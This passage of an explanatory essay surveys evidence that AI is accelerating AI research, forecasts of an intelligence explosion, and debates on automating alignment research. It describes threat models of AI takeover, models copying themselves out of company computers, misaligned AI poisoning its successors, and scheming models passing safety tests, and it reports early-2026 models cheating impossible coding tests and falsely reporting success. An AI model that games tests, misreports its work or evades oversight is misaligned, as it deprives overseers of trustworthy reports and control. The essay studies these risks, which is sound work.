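METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

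Outsiders can debate the benchmark trend, but they cannot check these judgements and have to take METR's word for the 80%. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include the analysis of specific bottlenecks, which is the part most relevant to whether an explosion is possible.

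Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August, it reported a significant speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

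The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace, if AI plausibly caused it, as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### How much of the research AI does

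Anthropic has published several figures on automation. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In a test of how much each new model can speed up some training code, the speedup rose from about 3x with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52x with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

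Such figures exaggerate the effect on research as a whole. Engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

METR's estimate offers a way to test that number. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much labour the doubling would take. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. If software and training compute each supply half of all progress in capabilities, and compute grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a software speedup of 2 to 3 times.

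Labour is in turn only one input to software research. If it matters as much as compute for experiments, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace.

Cotra means researchers who do everything ten times as fast, which is worth far more than a tenfold increase in staff. Davidson and Houlden's values imply that Anthropic would have needed 10 to 40 times as many researchers to get the same effect by hiring. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring would have been enough.

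Her answer is close to what the staff report, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation assumes an elasticity of 1, and a lower one would require more labour for the same result. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written earlier in 2026, was also sceptical of self-reports and judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely at the time.

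### What the evidence says about an explosion

METR's report led Davidson to expect full automation sooner. He took the report as only moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards, and explained why by dividing the feedback loop into three stages.

Better AI first has to supply more research labour, and Davidson changed his mind most about this stage. About two years' worth of progress on the ECI had produced much more useful labour than he would have predicted, so he now considers this stage much stronger.

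The extra labour then has to increase total research effort even though compute has not kept up. Davidson changed his view on this only slightly. The doubling at Anthropic counts against the most extreme view, on which more labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. In the table above, for instance, software progress could never become even twice as fast if ρ were −1, and twice as fast is the bottom of Cotra's range. But a ρ of −0.2 easily fits the evidence and would still limit progress later. No one tested what happens when training runs stop growing, so scale-dependent algorithms remain as much of a worry as before. Davidson thinks METR's failure to find bottlenecks counts a little against that worry, but METR was not confident and its analysis is redacted.

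Finally, the research effort has to produce better AI. If some of the acceleration in late 2025 had nothing to do with AI, a given amount of effort may have achieved more than expected, which makes this stage a bit stronger too. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the faster progress has to attribute it to the returns to research instead, unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew much faster. Davidson concluded that the evidence favours acceleration but that "it could still go either way". Even without acceleration, he expects automated research to make progress much faster than it is now.

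The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, drew a bolder conclusion from the same report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of their 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%.

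All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues reach similar dates by several methods. If AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments keeps improving at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher arrives by the end of 2027. They get late 2027 from Anthropic's figures on the share of its research tasks that AI does, and mid-2028 from its staff's reports of their own productivity. When they kept only the runs of their full model that match a speed-up of 1.7, the median moved earlier, to February 2027.

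These methods are less independent than they seem, since most use data from one company over about a year. The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's central estimate. If 1.4, the figure for all developers, is closer to the truth and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, that is the top of the range the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

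Other forecasters still disagree widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who once expected a slow takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz adds that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical.

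## "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" and the automation of safety research

If AI can do AI research, it can probably do other research too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both at Forethought, consider what that would mean for the rest of science and technology. They think a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow AI down.

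To show how disruptive such rapid progress would be, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would not think any faster, so it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

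### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by how many human researchers it would take to do the same work. This effort grows for two reasons. First, the cost of running AI at a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Second, the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 25-fold growth a year in the number of AI researchers that could run at once, not counting any gain from making them smarter.

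Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times as fast, since it increases by 2,400%, or 25-fold, each year. That ratio overstates the difference because growth compounds. At 4% a year, human effort would take about 82 years to grow 25-fold.

Fast growth from a tiny base changes little at first, so the argument concerns the decade after parity, the point at which AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers together. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" expects parity within two decades and perhaps much sooner. The table shows the paper's assumptions as multiples per year. Training compute and better algorithms count towards research effort because they also make it cheaper to run AI of a given ability.

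| Source of growth | Recent rate | Conservative decade after parity | Aggressive decade after parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5 | 1 (no growth) | 2 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Compute for running AI | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| AI research effort | at least 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Human researchers | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

In the conservative case, training runs have already reached the limits of the power supply, and there is no software feedback loop of the kind that Eth and Davidson studied. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, so it is ten million times larger after a decade.

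"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" uses a growth model like Davidson's, in which the pace of progress eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of research effort. Human effort takes about 41 years to grow fivefold. AI effort would grow that much every year, so each year would eventually bring about 41 years of progress at recent rates. The pace would take time to build up, and the paper calculates that the decade would bring more than 300 years of progress. A century of progress in a decade would require effort to grow only about 600-fold over that decade, or slightly less than double each year. The paper therefore forecasts a century of progress in a decade even if the feedback loop, to which it gives roughly even odds, never starts.

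Thinking is only part of research, which also needs equipment, experiments and sometimes years of waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress on average can be fast even if medicine and particle physics stand still, and that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments. To be cautious, they assume that these obstacles raise the required growth in effort about tenfold, to 10,000-fold. The conservative case exceeds this by a factor of a thousand. (One sentence in the paper puts that case at ten billion-fold, but this contradicts the paper's own table, and the argument works with the table's lower figure.)

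The tenfold allowance is the weakest step. It assumes that more thought can always make up for missing equipment, an assumption that critics of a software explosion reject for compute. If thought and equipment were as hard to substitute for each other as labour and compute are when ρ is −0.5, unlimited thought would raise research input at most fourfold, and no increase in AI effort could make progress ten times as fast. But people and AI would build more equipment, and mathematics needs little of it. A century's worth of progress could still happen, though it might contain far more theory and software, and far fewer new medicines and machines, than the last century did.

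### People and institutions

A new technology also has to reach the people who would use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. They criticise AI company executives who predict a compressed century, but they do not mention MacAskill and Moorhouse. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

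Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They treat this as a reason to ask whether simulations or new rules could make testing faster, and they criticise people who only name the bottleneck.

MacAskill and Moorhouse could accept most of this. They themselves mention drug trials as something AI cannot easily speed up, and they find rapid progress dangerous because institutions are slow. Their forecast is about how quickly new technology appears, while the objection is mainly about how quickly society changes afterwards. If both are right, benefits that depend on many people and regulators could come slowly, while a government or company that wanted a fleet of armed drones would need far fewer people's cooperation.

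The two sides differ more over whether AI can do the research. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. This is only an early result, and they plan to repeat the test with better models. If the gap persists, parity will come later than benchmarks suggest.

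### What can wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse list "grand challenges" that rapid progress would bring, including new weapons, extreme concentrations of power, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. A sceptic could answer that only alignment needs work now, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them better than people can.

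They accept this for some problems. If AI transforms drug discovery, its results will soon dwarf those of anyone searching for new drugs by hand today, and nanotechnology will probably come late enough that people can leave it mostly to AI. But other challenges arrive before aligned superintelligence. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. More capable AI could not then restore the balance of power, because that group would control it.

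Some opportunities also close early. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives often stay in office for years, so those in power when superintelligence arrives may have taken office well before.

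"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" uses a deal between the United States and China as an example of an opportunity that superintelligence cannot reopen. Before either country knows which will build superintelligence first, each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. A country with a 20% chance of winning should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to agree.

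However, a guaranteed fifth is worth the same on average as a one-in-five chance of everything, so the deal appeals only to governments that dislike the gamble. A government confident of winning would demand a larger share. Worse, the promise has to bind the winner when it is far stronger than the loser. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible would be very hard, and suggest that AI could help, for instance through automated armies that verifiably obey a treaty. The two countries would therefore have to negotiate before they know who will win, but might be unable to enforce the agreement until AI is more advanced. They can at least work out terms and inspection methods now, so that less remains to do in the short time when a deal is both attractive and enforceable.

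The list of challenges also includes AI takeover. This challenge can't be left to aligned superintelligence, because alignment has to be solved before aligned superintelligence can exist. But less capable AI could still do much of the work if safety research is automated early enough.

### Safety research in Davidson's forecasts

Davidson's 2023 simulation has no variable for alignment research, so it cannot show whether that research would keep up with AI capabilities. Davidson expected at the time that AI would be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. If so, developers could put a great deal of AI labour into alignment research before the most dangerous point, but with a median takeoff of three years, they would not have long to do it.

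Eth and Davidson want companies to have safeguards before automating AI research. Companies would measure their software progress continuously and disclose the results to trusted outsiders. Before training or deploying a new model, they would assess how much of their research it could do. They would also commit to taking specific precautions before building any system that would push software progress across the field beyond some threshold, such as five times its recent pace.

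Those precautions fall into three areas. Security would have to withstand state hackers and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's computers. Alignment techniques, confinement and internal monitoring would have to stop a misaligned AI from "poisoning" the development of its successors. Outsiders would have to approve high-stakes decisions in a way the public can follow.

METR estimated only a doubling of overall progress at Anthropic, which is below the threshold of five times the recent pace. But about two thirds of the range that Davidson and Houlden later gave for ASARA's initial speed-up lies above five on a logarithmic scale, so a company that waited for the measurements to reach the threshold could cross it with a single deployment. Eth and Davidson therefore also want companies to extrapolate from model tests and from how much AI already helps their staff. MacAskill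 and Moorhouse suggest a different trigger, such as the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. A company might find this easier to notice in advance, although the share of labour automated is a poor measure of how much faster progress has become.

### Which alignment work AI could take over first

The precautions rely on alignment techniques being good enough by the time a company needs them. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, published by Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that whether AI can help develop these techniques depends on the kind of work.

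Empirical alignment research consists of designing and running experiments, for instance to find out which training methods raise a model's score on a test of honesty. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to automate this work along with capabilities research, because the two need largely the same skills. He therefore sees little need to speed up the automation of empirical alignment research.

Conceptual research is the work of deciding what alignment should mean, how to achieve it and how to measure it. He includes benchmark design here, even though the same people now often design a benchmark and run the experiments. This work may lag because it has no clear, checkable signal of progress. An AI can try thousands of ways to raise a score, but it is much harder to tell whether the score measures the right thing.

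Direct alignment work is engineering on a particular AI system, such as checking its training data or monitoring it during training. AI already does some of this when developers train one model on another's feedback. In Cotton-Barratt's most ambitious version, an AI that already cares somewhat about being aligned reflects on each change to itself and accepts those that make it more aligned. He warns that it would be hard to know whether the AI was aligned enough at the start for this to work.

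A lag in conceptual research could make the abundance of experiments dangerous. If thousands of automated researchers optimise a poor measure of alignment, they may produce a model that scores well but is less aligned than if its developers had followed their best judgement. Cotton-Barratt therefore wants people to work now on better measures, and on training data, tools and benchmarks that would help AI do conceptual research. He thinks that if AI could do that research well, the alignment problem would be nearly solved, because AI could work out how to do the rest. He sees the main purpose of the other two kinds of work as avoiding catastrophe until then.

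Neither Davidson's reports nor Forethought's papers give a date for the automation of alignment research separate from the date for AI research in general. Cotton-Barratt comes closest, but he gives only a likely order of automation.

The 2023 model can be used to estimate how a lag in automating alignment research might limit its progress. If people still had to do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour on the other half would make the field at most eight times as productive, at Davidson's best guess for ρ. A company with ASARA would meanwhile have 900 times as much labour for capabilities research, though too little compute to make full use of it.

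### Research that people cannot easily check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful that automated experiments can help with the rest. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some work, including much of capabilities research, by whether a number goes up. Evaluation is less clear-cut in normal science, but experiments and mathematics still expose many errors. People evaluate conceptual research, like philosophy, mostly by thinking about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

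Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science, which he expects people to be able to evaluate fairly well. Automated researchers could then run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate the harder work. For instance, they could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems too hard for people to mark.

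He also takes some comfort from evaluation being a problem for capabilities research too. AI that cheats on tests or flatters its users makes a poor researcher in any field, so companies have a strong commercial reason to fix these faults. But a company can usually try again after a mistake in capabilities research leads to a failed training run, while a mistake in the case for a model's safety might leave nobody able to try again. Companies may also put off automating fields such as biology, where they would have to learn to judge less tidy work, until most of the intelligence explosion is over. Even if all the methods work, there may be too little time to use them, so Carlsmith regards restraint on capabilities as extremely important.

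Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute are less optimistic. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could lead people to confidently deploy a dangerous model, even if no AI tries to sabotage the work. In the paper's scenario, each generation of AI helps estimate the probability that the next is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't safely check by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge how strong that evidence is.

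AI learns to do such work partly from human approval. Where human judgement is systematically flawed, training rewards work that looks right to people, and the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. AI also makes mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an automated researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Obvious failures are already common on hard tasks. When developers gave models from early 2026 impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

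An assessment can also go wrong when every study in it is sound. Suppose a scheming model has an even chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would miss any scheming. The model's overall chance of passing all ten rises to about 10%, roughly a hundred times higher. Shared assumptions mislead human researchers too, but copies of one AI share their training and much of their way of thinking, and they can produce more studies than anyone has time to compare.

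These arguments apply to Carlsmith's plan to use experiments to improve the evaluation of everything else. Even experiments that look routine require judgements about which behaviour to look for and how to interpret the result. An AI's success on problems people can check also doesn't confirm that it will succeed on problems beyond their ability to check, unless researchers understand how it generalises from what it has learned. Bowkis and colleagues consider another approach, in which people break a difficult judgement into easier ones or have two AI systems debate it. They doubt that existing versions can combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence.

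The disagreement is partly about how far automation has to go. Carlsmith mainly wants AI that matches the best human alignment researchers, with people still checking its work. Bowkis and colleagues consider a chain of assessments extending to arbitrarily powerful AI, where one bad assessment can undermine all the later ones. Carlsmith's hope is more plausible for the early assessments, while people can still follow the work. But the precautions that Eth and Davidson propose would require a reliable judgement about alignment just when progress is accelerating and reviewers have the least time.

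Bowkis and colleagues have not measured how often such errors would go unnoticed, but they suggest ways to find out. One team could have an AI hide errors in research papers while another team, with AI's help, tries to find them. Researchers could also give an AI the notes from a finished project it has never seen, ask it to continue the work, and compare its conclusions with the known results.
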